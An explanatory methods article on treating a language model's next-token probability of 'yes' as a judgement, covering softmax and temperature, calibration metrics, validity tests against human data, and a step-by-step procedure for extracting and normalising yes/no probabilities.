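# Reading a language model's probability of "yes" as a judgement: how it is done and when it is valid

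## What a "yes" probability is, and why experimenters use it

A large language model is a neural network that reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Researchers now give these models experiments written for people, in which a short story is followed by a question about who was to blame, what a character believes or whether an act was permissible. The question often has a yes-or-no answer. The researcher can then record the probability of "yes" as the next word and treat it as the model's judgement, instead of having the model write an answer. A probability of 0.95 is read as a firm yes, and 0.5 as a toss-up.

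Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, a comparison of human and model judgements, give a story of this kind. Lightly reworded, it runs:

> A merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it. Billy is not allowed to get on, but he climbs on anyway. The weight of the two children breaks the horse. Did Billy cause the horse to break?

People tend to answer yes, although the horse would not have broken without Suzy either. To put the question to a model, the researcher sends story and question as one text that stops exactly where the answer should begin:

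```
[story] Did Billy cause the horse to break? Answer yes or no. Answer:
next token:    yes 0.60    no 0.30    everything else 0.10
```

These figures are illustrative, but a real reading has the same form. A study can report the 0.60 directly, or divide it by the two answers' combined probability, 0.90, to get about 0.67.

### How text becomes a number

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. English tokens are mostly close to whole words, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), but they often include the space before the word, and they can differ with capitalisation. So "yes" and "Yes" can be separate entries in the model's vocabulary, each with its own probability.

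A language model produces an answer one token at a time. The software first assembles the prompt, including any system prompt, which is a standing instruction that the developer puts before the user's text. It splits the prompt into tokens, converts each token to a list of numbers and passes these through the layers of the network. The network outputs a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. An experimenter who reads the probability of "yes" stops this loop before the software picks a token.

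Inside the network the distribution starts life as a set of scores. Each token in the vocabulary gets a logit, a real number that can be positive or negative, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(t_i \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $t_i$, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to 1. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), written for social scientists, presents softmax as the logistic function extended from two outcomes to many. The network reduces the text to a list of features, which correspond to the predictors in a logistic regression, and each token has its own learned weights, which correspond to the coefficients.

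Jurafsky and Martin use a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Adding 5 to all four logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels, so only the differences between logits matter. In Billy's case, "yes" is twice as probable as "no" because its logit is higher by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2 (this difference is the log-odds). The probabilities of all tokens must also sum to 1, so if a change in wording makes "probably" a more likely reply, "yes" or some other token must become less likely.

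The temperature setting can distort these probabilities. Most software lets the user divide the logits by this number before the softmax. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1, while at 10 the four words are nearly equally probable. The network is the same at every temperature. In their philosophical analysis *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) suggest the value used in training, typically 1, as the least arbitrary choice. A yes-probability read at any other temperature is hard to interpret.

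### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

What the distribution describes depends on how developers trained the model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the network to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, whose probability for "yes" is an estimate of how often text like the prompt continues with "yes". Base models can answer questions because their training text contains many questions followed by answers, but they can also fail to answer. Jurafsky and Martin reprint an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which a model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced only another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old.

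Instruction tuning deals with that by training the base model further on instructions paired with suitable responses. Developers usually then add preference alignment, in which people or other models choose between two candidate responses and training makes the chosen one more probable and the rejected one less so. "Instruction-tuned" commonly covers models that have been through both. For such a model, the probability of "yes" depends partly on which replies the developers and raters wanted, so it is no longer an estimate of how ordinary text continues. A base model and its instruction-tuned version can therefore give quite different probabilities for Billy without either malfunctioning.

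Reasoning models are also trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics, and they learn to write out intermediate steps before answering. The most likely token straight after the question is therefore the first word of the reasoning, and "yes" may have almost no probability there, whatever the final answer turns out to be. When the model reaches its answer, the probability of "yes" also depends on the reasoning it has just written, so a second run with different reasoning can give a different number.

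### Why the number appeals

A written answer carries less information than the probability of "yes". Suppose the experimenter edits the story so that Billy *is* allowed on the horse, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.60 to 0.52. A study that records only the most likely answer finds no effect of permission, because that answer is "yes" both times, but a study that records probabilities finds a drop of 0.08. Nie and colleagues estimate the effect of each story feature as the average probability of "yes" over stories that have the feature minus the average over stories that lack it.

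The alternative is to sample many answers from the model and count them. As Keeling and Street point out, under plain random sampling the share of each one-token answer converges on that token's probability, so counting is a slow way to estimate a number the network has already computed. If the true probability is 0.60, 25 sampled answers give a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and reducing that to one point takes 2,400 samples. Reading the probability directly takes one query and has no sampling error, though for a reasoning model this holds only once the reasoning is fixed.

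Experimenters also use the probability of "yes" to compare models with people. Psychologists have spent decades writing vignettes in which changing a few words shifts what readers conclude, and a language model can be given the same vignettes unchanged. Nie and colleagues transcribed 144 stories about causes from 20 papers and 62 about moral permissibility from another four, and collected yes/no answers from 25 people for each story. The share of people who answered yes and the model's probability of "yes" both run from 0 to 1, which makes it tempting to compare them directly. The researchers could not get token probabilities from some of the models. For a few stories they sampled ten answers from such models at a high temperature, got the same answer every time, and from then on took one answer per story and scored it as a probability of 1. The probability of "yes" for those models was therefore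 always 0 or 1, except for an occasional "not sure" scored as 0.5.

The practice began in linguistics. From about 2016, according to Hu and Levy's *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023), researchers tested a model's grammar by comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys to the cabinet", without asking the model a question. After GPT-3 made prompting popular in 2020, researchers began to ask models whether a sentence was good English, yes or no. On the six models that Hu and Levy tested, comparing probabilities directly generally worked as well as asking, or better. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) finds that, among newer models, asking works only with sufficiently large ones, but with those it can be the more robust method for sentences unlike the model's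 own typical style. Researchers have not always been able to get the probabilities they need. Two days before Hu and Levy's paper was accepted, OpenAI stopped supplying the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models. *MacBehaviour* (2024), an R package for running behavioural experiments on language models, can request the probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, where the provider allows it. Much current work avoids the problem by using open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), for example, gave 192 passages to 41 open-weight models and compared the probabilities of two words, one for an object's original location and one for its final location.

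### When a number measures something

A bathroom scale registers force. It is a sound way to track body weight, but using it to track fitness involves a further claim, which an extra decimal place on the display would not support. Fitness is a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Researchers measure constructs indirectly, through indicators such as survey answers or behaviour in tests. Moral judgements, causal judgements and degrees of belief are all constructs in this sense.

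A measurement is reliable if it gives consistent results, even if they are wrong. A scale that shows 73 kilograms every time for a person who weighs 70 is reliable but inaccurate. Sending the same prompt to the same model twice is a weak test of a yes-probability's reliability, because the model repeats the same arithmetic and returns the same number, or very nearly. A more demanding test varies the question. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) checks whether scores stay consistent across different versions of the items and prompts, including versions with the answer options in reverse order. If "Did Billy cause the horse to break?" gives 0.60 and "Was Billy the cause of the horse breaking?" gives 0.35, the measurement is unreliable, even if each wording gives exactly the same figure every time.

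Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a number as a measure of the construct. The classic account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl published in 1955, divides it into a convergent side and a discriminant side. The convergent side is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, as when a bathroom scale matches the one at the doctor's. The discriminant side is whether the measure is unaffected by things it should not measure, so the scale's reading should not rise when the bathroom gets warmer. Two measures of one construct should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with measures of something else.

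In the merry-go-round example, convergent evidence would be that the model also names Billy as the cause when it explains the accident in its own words. Discriminant evidence would be that forbidding Billy to climb on raises the probability of "yes" to the causal question but doesn't change it for "Is Suzy on the horse?"

Convergent evidence alone can mislead. If a shyness questionnaire always counts "yes" towards shyness, people who say yes to nearly anything will score as shy. They will also score as shy on a second questionnaire built the same way, so the two will agree partly because they share a flaw. One way to address this is to check the answers against behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-reports on rating scales with human ratings of 2,500 responses the models had written, and the two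 did not match.

### From a probability to a judgement

For a given prompt and temperature, it is a fact that a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 as the next token. We draw an inference from this fact when we say that the model judges Billy to be the cause, with moderate confidence. Keeling and Street argue that this kind of inference requires what they call a bridge principle, because output probabilities belong to tokens and degrees of belief belong to propositions. The simplest candidate, which equates the model's degree of belief with the probability of "Yes", can assign the model two degrees of belief in one proposition. A model can give "Yes" different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", although both questions are about the same proposition.

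A version of this problem remains even if models have no beliefs. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, observes that a "yes" is at once a verdict, a particular word and an option at a particular place in the printed list. A model's tendency to favour any of these can raise the probability of "yes". Survey researchers know of a similar problem in people, and *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) builds on their distinction between a person's attitude and how that person maps it onto "yes" and "no".

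So Billy's 0.60 has several possible explanations, and we can't distinguish between them from the number alone. The model may be responding to the broken rule, as people do. Or "yes" may be more probable because the prompt offers it first ("Answer yes or no"), because questions of the form "Did X cause Y?" were mostly answered "yes" in the training text, or because raters preferred agreeable replies.

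## Deciding what the number should stand for

A researcher can interpret a probability of 0.7 for "yes" as the model's confidence that a statement is true, the strength of a graded judgement, the share of people who would say yes, or how often this model would say yes over many runs. Each interpretation implies a prediction that could turn out false, so each has its own test.

| Reading of 0.7 | What should hold if the reading is right | What the test needs |
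|---|---|---|
| Confidence that a statement is true | About 70% of the statements that get 0.7 are true | Many statements with known answers |
| Strength of a graded judgement | Items that people rate higher get higher probabilities | Human ratings of many items |
| Share of people who would say yes | About 70% of people say yes to this item | Yes/no answers from a specified group of people |
| How often this model would say yes | About 70% of the model's sampled answers are "yes" | Repeated runs of the same prompt |

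One value can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", 70 of 100 people in a survey also say yes, and so do 70 of 100 answers sampled from the model. The number then correctly describes both the people and the model's behaviour. But it is badly off as a measure of confidence, because the capital is Canberra, and if the model gives 0.7 to a hundred popular misconceptions like this one, none of them will be true.

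If a question has no answer key, the model's probability of "yes" can't be read as confidence to be checked against the right answer. For example, if the model gives 0.60 for "Did Billy cause the horse to break?", nobody can check whether that is the right amount of confidence. The share of people who answer "yes" doesn't measure confidence either, because if 60 of 100 people say that Billy caused it, all 100 may be certain of their answers.

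### Confidence that a statement is true

Calibration is the test for confidence. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the statements to which it gives 0.7 are true, and likewise at every other level. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran this test on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Their prompt had roughly this form:

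```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed answer: Sydney
Is this answer (A) True or (B) False?
The proposed answer is:
```

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" calls the probability of the "True" option P(True). To get statements with known answers, the researchers used each of a set of existing multiple-choice questions twice, once with the correct answer and once with a randomly chosen wrong one. The 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

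This result depended on the format. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, the models did best when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. P(True) also did worse when the model had generated the proposed answer itself. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and typically stayed near 0.5. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. P(True) can therefore rank answers reasonably well even when its values can't be read as percentages.

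Researchers usually summarise calibration as the expected calibration error. They sort the predictions into bins, often ten, and compare the average probability in each bin with the share of statements that were true:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true}_m - \text{average probability}_m\,\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. A score of zero is perfect. If a bin contains 100 statements with an average probability of 0.7 and only 50 are true, that bin has an error of 0.2.

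Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a model that reports the base rate for every item is calibrated. If half the statements in a test are true, answering 0.5 every time gives a calibration error of zero but no information about any particular statement. Calibration is a property of groups of items. Real data rarely let us check the probability for a single item, because each item has one outcome and its true probability is unknown. Dai and colleagues solved this by simulating the outcomes, so that the true probabilities are known. In one of their three artificial worlds, a memo describes a paper submitted to a journal, and the rules of the simulation give that paper a 0.860 chance of acceptance. They can then score a model's answer of 0.7 for that memo against 0.860, which nobody can do for a vignette about blame.

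The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), helps to expose uninformative calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, report both measures for P(True). They used exam questions with four options and asked about each option separately, so one proposed answer in four was true. Answering 0.25 every time would give a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. Three of their six models illustrate the range:

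| Model | Base: calibration error | Base: Brier score | Instruction-tuned, chat format: calibration error | Instruction-tuned, chat format: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.113 | 0.183 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.318 | 0.317 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.655 | 0.652 |

The small Gemma base model has the lowest calibration error here, but it would get almost exactly the same Brier score by always giving a probability of 0.25. Its P(True) therefore hardly distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. The Llama base model is nearly as well calibrated and does distinguish them. Reporting only calibration error would make the two models look equally good.

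The right-hand columns matter more for current practice because most experimenters use instruction-tuned models. The small Gemma model's error of 0.655 is not far from the 0.75 it would get by answering "True" with certainty every time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found higher calibration error after instruction tuning when they used the probabilities of the four answer letters instead of P(True). Averaged over the six models, the error rose by 0.158 from the base model to the instruction-tuned model in its chat format, although accuracy also rose. Instruction tuning accounted for 0.131 of this increase, and the chat template, the markup that separates the user's messages from the model's, accounted for the rest.

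Moving the same proposed answer from the user's message to the model's own earlier message raised P(True) by 0.158 on average, and by 0.312 for the small Gemma model. The proposition and the evidence for it were the same in both versions. I therefore doubt that P(True) is simply the model's confidence in a proposition, since it also depends on who appears to have proposed the answer.

Some kinds of later training damage calibration more than others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further on example responses were better calibrated, while a version that also had preference training was significantly miscalibrated. This may be because next-token prediction penalises a model for giving 0.95 to something that happens 70% of the time, whereas preference training only requires the preferred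 response to become more probable than the other. Calibration error also varies a lot between models. On a set of science questions, *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.06 to 0.08 for one small model's True/False probabilities and 0.32 to 0.34 for another's.

Miscalibration sometimes has a simple fix. Kadavath and colleagues found that an early preference-trained model looked badly miscalibrated, and that dividing its logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different sets of questions. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, this changes a probability of 0.95 to about 0.76 and leaves the order of the items unchanged. But finding the right temperature requires questions with known answers, and a value found on trivia may not suit questions about blame.

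### Chances stated in the text

The correct probability of a single item is known without simulation when the prompt states it. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) wrote sentences in which someone reaches blindly into a bag of marbles of two colours, and read the probabilities that language models gave the two colour words. With 98 blue and 99 red marbles, "red" should get just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

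One study tested twelve models on 165,000 marble problems and two smaller sets, one about everyday situations and one about picking numbers from a range. Each model's score was the distance between its probabilities and the correct ones, so 0 is perfect. On the marble problems, the instruction-tuned models scored between 0.30 and 0.55. A rule that always puts 70% on the more numerous colour scored 0.15, better than any of them.

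The errors depended on the order in which the text mentioned the colours, which had nothing to do with the marbles. When purple came first, GPT-4o-mini put most of its probability on purple for all 100 pairs of numbers. When white came first, it tended to favour the colour with the larger number. The base models were hard to assess because they put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the two colours combined, and the rest on other continuations.

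GPT-4o may give red 99.7% because it is consistently making the best guess. Red is slightly more likely, so someone who has to name a single colour should say red every time. But the researchers had told the instruction-tuned models to match the numbers, so at best this would be the right answer to a different request. If GPT-4o is answering this way, its probability also can't be read as confidence, since a value near 1 would mean only that one answer is a little better than the other. A "yes" of 0.99 to a question about Billy could then come from judging "yes" only slightly more likely than "no".

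### How often this model would say yes

The marble result is not a problem for a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves. The probability is a valid measure of behaviour almost by definition. If GPT-4o gives "red" a probability of 99.7%, about 997 of 1,000 sampled answers will be "red", however many blue marbles there are.

The probability of "yes" predicts how often the model will begin its answer with "yes" over repeated runs only if those runs use the same prompt and a temperature of 1. Many programs also discard the less likely tokens before sampling, which makes a probable "yes" appear even more often. In the merry-go-round example, the raw probability of 0.60 predicts that about 60 of 100 runs will begin with "yes", while the divided probability of 0.67 predicts the share of "yes" among only the runs that begin with "yes" or "no".

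For reasoning models, the probability read after one chain of reasoning does not give the answer. The frequency of "yes" is an average over all the reasoning the model might write:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_{r} P(r)\,P(\text{yes} \mid r)$$

where $r$ runs over the possible reasoning texts. Suppose that 70% of these texts lead to a "yes" with probability 0.99, and the other 30% lead to a "yes" with probability 0.01. The model will say yes in about 70% of runs, yet any single reading will be 0.99 or 0.01. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so the researcher has to sample complete answers and count them.

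A frequency that passes this test may still not match the distribution the researcher had in mind, because models are poor at producing a requested distribution. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 statistical distributions. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar trouble with a task close to a yes/no question, in which the model must answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. So telling a model to answer like a group in which 70% agree won't reliably produce a 0.7 probability of "yes".

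This may depend partly on training. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, trained 12 models on requests for random numbers and tested them on kinds of distribution left out of the training. The typical error fell by a factor of two to four. Some models got worse at other tasks, especially arithmetic. Without such training, it is safer to treat the frequency as a fact about one model and one prompt.

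### The strength of a graded judgement

Many judgements come in degrees. A person can think that someone was partly to blame, or that an act was somewhat wrong, and psychologists usually record this on a rating scale. An experimenter who reads P(yes) as a rating hopes that "yes" becomes more probable as the model's judgement becomes stronger.

A yes/no question is an awkward instrument for this, because 0.5 can arise in two ways. The model may treat Billy as half a cause, or it may treat him as a full cause or no cause with equal probability. Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 separates the two, since in one case the probability gathers on 3 and in the other it splits between 1 and 5. Researchers who want a single number can then compute an expected rating:

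$$E = \sum_{k} k \, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$. (Both cases have an expected rating of 3, so it is worth looking at the whole distribution first.) *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) uses expected ratings to study how far models accept general statements, such as "tigers have stripes". They correlated at 0.77 to 0.99 with the ratings that the same models wrote out, depending on the model and the question. That is agreement between two measures of one model, though, and the graded reading also needs ratings from people.

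The test with people concerns order. If people rate one act as worse than another, the model's probability should be higher for it too, and a rank correlation over many items shows how often this holds. The test doesn't require the values to match. An invented example with four stories, in which the share of people who say yes takes the place of a rating, shows how far order and values can come apart:

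| | Story 1 | Story 2 | Story 3 | Story 4 | Average distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Model A puts the stories in exactly the right order, but its numbers are more than twice as far from people's as model B's, which don't depend on the story at all. A is the better model for finding out which stories attract more blame. Neither model is useful for estimating what percentage of people would say yes, unless A's numbers are corrected, even though B has the smaller error.

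### The share of people who would say yes

The human answers in *MoCa* can be used to test directly whether a model's P(yes) matches the share of people who said yes. Nie and colleagues first sorted the stories into yes, no and ambiguous. They counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of people said yes, and applied the same band to a model's probability. Based on people's answers, 48 of the 144 causal stories were yes, 50 were no and 46 were ambiguous. Of the 62 moral stories, 29 were ambiguous.

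Twenty-five answers per story is a small sample for sorting stories into classes. Even if the wider population splits 50/50 on a story, a sample of 25 will fall outside the band about 23% of the time. Some stories are probably in the wrong class by chance, and a model that matched the population perfectly would lose points on them.

Nie and colleagues also compared the numbers without classes. Three of their measures are useful here. The first, AUC, concerns only order. Take one story to which people mostly say yes and one to which they mostly say no: AUC is the chance that the model gives the higher probability to the "yes" story, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the model's probability and the human share. Cross-entropy averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to people's answer, which punishes confident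 mistakes heavily. These are the results for three models on the causal stories, without solved examples in the prompt:

| Model | AUC (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT3.5-davinci-v2 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| GPT3.5-davinci-v3 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.65 |

davinci-v3 ordered the stories better than davinci-v2, but its numbers were further from people's. davinci-v2 did slightly worse than a model that answered 0.5 every time, which would have a cross-entropy of 0.69. davinci-v3's cross-entropy of 1.39 is what a model would get by giving people's answer a probability of 0.25 each time. Alpaca-7B, a much smaller model, had the lowest error and cross-entropy of all the models tested, but it could hardly tell a "yes" story from a "no" story. It resembles model B in the invented example.

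OpenAI had trained davinci-v3 with human preferences, and this kind of training tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1. That would explain the pattern on the causal stories. On the moral stories, the newer model did worse on every measure, including how well it ranked the cases (AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.61). These models are several years old, so their results aren't a fair basis for judging current ones. The measurement problem is the same, though, because evidence that a model ranks cases as people do isn't evidence that its probabilities match people's, or vice versa.

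The same problem affects studies of single story features. Nie and colleagues report that davinci-v3 tended more strongly than people to pick out abnormal events as causes. But if a model's yes-probabilities are generally more extreme, a feature can make a larger average difference even when the model is no more sensitive to abnormality than people are. Comparing the size of an effect between models and people requires values that mean the same thing for both, though the right order is enough to compare its direction.

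A model's probabilities can reflect how much people disagree on a question while carrying almost no information about which answers they prefer. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025) tested ten open-weight models on 2,998 multiple-choice questions from opinion surveys. The models' most likely answer matched the most popular human answer 27% to 43% of the time, compared with 26.5% for guessing, and their ranking of all the options was no closer to people's than a random ranking. But the models spread their probability more widely on questions where people disagreed more, with a correlation of at least 0.5 for every model. On exam questions, the same measures of spread also gave moderate to strong evidence of calibration.

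The wording of the question can also change what the probability stands for. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (2025) reads the yes-probability for two questions about each statement: whether the model agrees, and whether most people would agree. For the second question, the probability stands for the model's confidence that most people agree, not the share of people who do. If 70% of people agree with a statement, the correct answer to "Would most people agree?" is yes, and a model that knew this should give "yes" a probability near 1, not 0.7.

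### A population or a person

Even a number that is close to a population's answers may not predict any one member's answers well. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested this on decision models, which appeared in autumn 2026 and return a probability for every point of a rating scale without writing any text. They used data from 263 Lithuanian employees who had answered 68 questions about their work. Each of the 14 models received profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and position, and predicted how each person would answer.

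Averaged over the 100 profiles, the probabilities came fairly close to the distribution of human answers. On a measure of difference where 0 means identical distributions, the models scored between 0.037 and 0.156. Rounding each prediction to a single answer raised the scores to between 0.218 and 0.411, because it discards the spread. Suppose a model gives the five points of a scale probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 for every respondent. The expected rating is 3, so every rounded answer is 3, even though the model put 60% of its probability on the other four points.

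The same probabilities were poor forecasts of individuals' answers. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared them with a forecast that uses no information about the person, namely the answer frequencies of the 163 respondents outside the group of 100. All 14 models did worse than this forecast, by 6% to 55% (median 20%). Most of the shortfall came from the models' averages, which were closer to the human distribution than rounded answers but not as close as other people's answers. The models' forecasts also differed more between respondents than the profiles justified.

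The models still seem to have made some use of the profiles. Their expected ratings ranked respondents about as well as a regression fitted to real answers, though both did so poorly, with an average rank correlation of 0.10 to 0.19 for the models and 0.15 for the regression. The regression beat the plain frequencies by only 1.0%, so these profiles contain little that helps predict a person's answers. When the researchers mixed each model's forecast with the frequencies, the best mixture gave the model a weight of only 5% to 25% and was about as good as the frequencies alone.

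The researcher must also choose a rule for turning the probabilities into answers. Drawing one answer at random from each distribution brings the spread of answers closer to that of humans for every model, but it weakens the correlations between questions because each answer is drawn independently. With one model, Jev 1.13, an overall score for similarity to human data rose from 0.681 to 0.786 when the researchers took the most probable answer instead of the rounded average. Most of that rise came from the noisiest part of the score. Because the score changed while the probabilities stayed the same, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend fixing the rule before computing any scores.

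## Getting the number out of the model

Decision models return a finished probability, but with an ordinary language model the researcher has to calculate it. This requires choosing where in the text to read the probabilities, which tokens count as "yes", and what to do with the probability on tokens that count as neither answer. Any of these choices can change the result, so they belong in the rule that the researcher fixes before computing scores.

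The procedure has seven steps:

1. Put the story and question into the model's chat template.
2. Fix the answer slot, the position in the text where the answer should begin.
3. List the surface forms of each answer, which are the different strings that express it, such as "Yes", " yes" (with a space in front) and "YES".
4. Add up the probabilities of the "yes" forms at the answer slot, and do the same for the "no" forms.
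5. Add the two totals to get the coverage, which is the share of the model's probability that falls on the allowed answers at all.
6. Divide the "yes" total by the coverage to get the normalised yes-probability.
7. Subtract the logarithm of the "no" total from the logarithm of the "yes" total to get the log-odds.

Here is one reading with invented figures:

| Next token | Probability | Log-probability |
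|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.12 | −2.12 |
| " yes" | 0.03 | −3.51 |
| "No" | 0.04 | −3.22 |
| " no" | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Everything else | 0.80 | |

The "yes" forms add up to 0.15 and the "no" forms to 0.05, so the coverage is 0.20. The normalised yes-probability is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75, and the log-odds are ln(0.15 / 0.05) = 1.10. These last two numbers give the same information on different scales. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a normalised yes-probability of 0.5, and the log-odds are positive when "yes" is more probable and negative when "no" is.

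Most software reports log-probabilities, because the probabilities of long strings become too small for a computer to store. The log-sum-exp formula adds probabilities in this form:

$$\log P(\text{yes}) = m + \log \sum_i e^{\ell_i - m}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the log-probability of the $i$-th "yes" form and $m$ is the largest of them. Subtracting $m$ first keeps the exponentials in a range the computer can handle. For −2.12 and −3.51 the result is −1.90, the logarithm of 0.15.

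### Where to read and what to count

The chat template matters because developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in a particular markup, with markers where each message begins and ends. Libraries for open-weight models usually include a function that adds the markers. A researcher who leaves them out is testing the model on a kind of text it wasn't tuned for. Base models don't need a template because they haven't had this tuning.

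In a chat format, the answer slot comes right after the marker that opens the model's reply. Some reasoning models' templates then open a block of reasoning, where a "yes" would only be the first word of the reasoning. The researcher can also write the beginning of the reply, for example "The answer is", so that a verdict has to come next. This raises coverage, but words in the model's own turn can affect the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues raised P(True) just by moving the proposed answer into the model's turn.

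A space at the end of the prompt causes trouble with base models. After "Answer:", the natural next token is " yes", which includes the space. If the researcher has already typed a space after the colon, that token would produce two spaces, so its probability drops. The probability moves to "yes" without a space, or to something else, because the tokeniser rarely splits ordinary text between a space and the word after it. The software package cappr, which returns log-probabilities for a fixed set of answers, has a setting for whether a space joins the prompt to the answer.

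The probabilities of the different forms can be added because only one token can come next, so no reply is counted twice. But if the list contains both "Yes" and "Yes," with a comma, some replies are counted twice, because every reply that begins with the second also begins with the first. A form can also take more than one token. If a tokeniser splits "YES" into "Y" and "ES", the probability of "YES" is the probability of "Y" multiplied by the probability of "ES" after "Y", which means adding their log-probabilities.

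The first token can also misrepresent the full answer. "No doubt he did" starts with "No" but means yes, and "Yes and no" means neither. The simplest check is to let the model finish a few dozen replies and see whether those that begin with "No" deny the claim. If many don't, the researcher can count only one-word replies, multiplying the probability of "No" by the probability that the reply ends there.

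### When most of the probability lies elsewhere

The example has a normalised yes-probability of 0.75, but a model that put 0.75 on "yes" and 0.25 on "no" would have the same value and the same log-odds. In the example, the two answers together hold only a fifth of the probability for the next token, while in the other model they hold all of it. A script that applies softmax to the "yes" and "no" logits alone returns 0.75 in both cases, because the rest of the vocabulary cancels out. It never computes the coverage, so its output doesn't warn the user when coverage is low.

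Suppose the question is whether Billy caused the horse to break, and the missing 80% of the probability is on "Billy", "The", "It" and other openings of full sentences. Those sentences may also answer the question. If all of them say that Billy was the cause, 95% of the model's replies amount to "yes", and if none of them do, only 15% of replies do. In general, the share of replies that amount to "yes" lies between P(yes) and 1 − P(no), a range whose width is 1 minus the coverage. In the first merry-go-round example, with 0.60 on "yes" and 0.30 on "no", the range is only 0.60 to 0.70.

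There is little reason to expect the one-word replies to be a fair sample of all replies. A model may agree with a single "Yes" but disagree in a longer reply that begins "While Billy did climb on…". If three-quarters of the longer replies in the example deny that Billy was the cause, the overall share of yes is 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.35. The normalised value of 0.75 would then wrongly suggest that the model usually answers yes.

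Low coverage is common in base models, as in Lovering and colleagues' marble problems. It can also change from one version of a story to the next, which is a problem for experiments that compare versions:

| Version of the story | P(yes) | P(no) | Coverage | Normalised | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Edit A | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
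| Edit B | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 1.79 |

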